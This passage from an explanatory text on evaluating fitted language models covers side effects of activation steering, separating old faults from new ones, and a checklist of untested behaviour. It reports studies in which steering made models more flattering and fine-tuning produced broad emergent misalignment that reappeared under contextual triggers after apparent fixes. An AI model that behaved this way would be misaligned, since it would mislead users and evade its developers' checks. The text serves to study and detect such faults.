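These studies used supervised training on harmful data, and a rank-1 adapter on every layer of a large model has millions of parameters. None of them tested such a tiny adapter trained on correct mathematics, so they don't show that the 13-parameter mathematics adapter causes misalignment. The mathematics scores don't measure misalignment, so they can't show whether the adapter causes it either.

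### Side effects of steering

Activation steering can have just two fitted parameters. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers record the activations for answers that show a behaviour, such as flattery, and for answers that don't. The average difference between them is a direction $v$. While the model runs, they add a multiple of it to the activations $x$ at one layer:

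$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The fitted parameters are the choice of layer and the strength $\alpha$.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the steering layer and strength with unusual care. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in each of four models, making 56 conditions. Raj picked the layer using questions with two possible answers, then picked the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three protected benchmarks by more than a set limit, after allowing for sampling error. Both choices were then fixed before Raj ran new tests.

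The intended changes held up on new questions, where the probability of the desired answer rose by an average of 0.124 across all the chosen settings, compared with 0.125 on the selection questions. Scores on the protected benchmarks held up less reliably, with 44 of 55 settings staying within a 3-point limit on new questions.

Accuracy on GSM8K, which was not protected, fell by 10.2 points on average. The evidence for individual settings is weak, because Raj used only 64 questions and the confidence interval excluded zero in 14 of the 56 conditions. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. Steering against hallucination (made-up claims) had worked on the two-choice questions but didn't reduce it in written answers, where a judge model rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

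In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models. They chose the layer and strength by performance on one target behaviour, and by default discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. They then measured the other behaviours across 18 datasets. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, got worse by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political views to the left by up to 28% and another's to the right by up to 25%.

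Reasoning scores in *SteeringSafety* shifted by less than 2% on average. The apparent conflict with Raj's GSM8K result may arise because the main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* were multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to work through a written solution. The studies also used different models and steering strengths. Whatever the cause, a stable score on one kind of reasoning test is weak evidence about performance on another.

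The broadest survey is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and used a judge model to score 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, with answers becoming either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer.

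As a precaution, developers often check whether the steering direction resembles the direction for a behaviour they want to protect. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the effects often aren't symmetrical. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made its answers less thorough.

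### Telling old faults from new ones

Developers can separate old faults from those the fit introduced by running the same test before and after the fit. The first result shows the old fault, and the change between the results shows the new one. In the law and medicine example, the fit introduced all of the error in chemistry and part of the error in physics.

Faults that a fit caused need different repairs from faults that were already there. Setting the steering strength back to zero should restore Raj's GSM8K scores, but no steering strength will teach a model something it never knew. Sometimes developers can also prove that a fit didn't cause a fault. For example, a confidence temperature never changes which answer the model ranks first, so any wrong answers it gives after the fit were also wrong before it.

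Emergent misalignment is only partly new. The misaligned answers are new, and removing the adapter should remove them. But Drake and Eberstadt detected the misaligned persona in the model before its alignment training. Removing the adapter leaves that persona in the model, and another fit could strengthen it.

Misalignment can persist after a fix that appears to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests three ways to prevent or reduce emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning again on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts during training so that the model is less likely to generalise the bad behaviour. All three could appear successful on standard tests, yet broad misalignment returned when the prompt contained certain contextual triggers. Drake and Eberstadt had reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to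 0.0% with inoculation prompting, but they measured this on their eight standard questions.

To measure a change precisely, developers should compare answers one by one. Suppose that on 400 questions, 30 answers go from right to wrong after a fit and 10 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 10 - (30-10)^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.016$$

The fall is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 64 questions and the same rates, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and the developers couldn't tell whether the fall was due to chance. The developers should also read the 30 new errors to see what they have in common.

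### How to list what a fit leaves unchecked

Developers can draw up the list in five steps:

1. Write down every score that influenced the fit, including scores used to choose a layer, a learning rate or a version of the model. Record the kind of prompt, the form of the answer and the grading rule.
2. List the behaviour that the product needs, based on its users' tasks and the developers' own rules on matters such as refusals and honesty. Cross out an item only if one of the recorded scores measures it in the same form. A two-choice test of hallucination doesn't cover written answers.
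3. Look for changes that nobody listed. Run the original and the fitted system on the same varied prompts, including many unrelated to the task, and read the pairs of answers that differ most.
4. Test the most important remaining items before and after the fit, and record whether each fault is old or new.
5. Report everything else as unchecked, along with untested conditions such as other languages, long conversations and prompts that resemble the training data.

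For four of the fits in this section and earlier ones, the result of the first two steps might begin like this:

| Fit | What the scores measured | Examples of unchecked behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 13-parameter adapter | Correct final answers in mathematics | Valid reasoning, refusals, medical advice |
| Insecure-code adapter | Match with the training examples | Answers to questions unrelated to code |
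| Steering strength | Two-choice questions and three protected benchmarks | Written arithmetic, free text |
| Confidence temperature | Average loss over all questions | Calibration in each subject |

Forecasts can help developers decide what to test first. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects from the unsteered model alone, and got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the effects they flagged as large. That is accurate enough to help prioritise tests, but not to replace them. Measuring everything takes a lot of work, as their full survey required about 128,000 answers per model, each scored on all 67 behaviours.

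Even a survey of that size covers only the behaviours and prompts that somebody chose. The inoculation experiments in *Conditional misalignment* show that triggers can be hard to predict. Developers should therefore keep adding to the survey after release, as users' reports and reviews of real conversations reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test.
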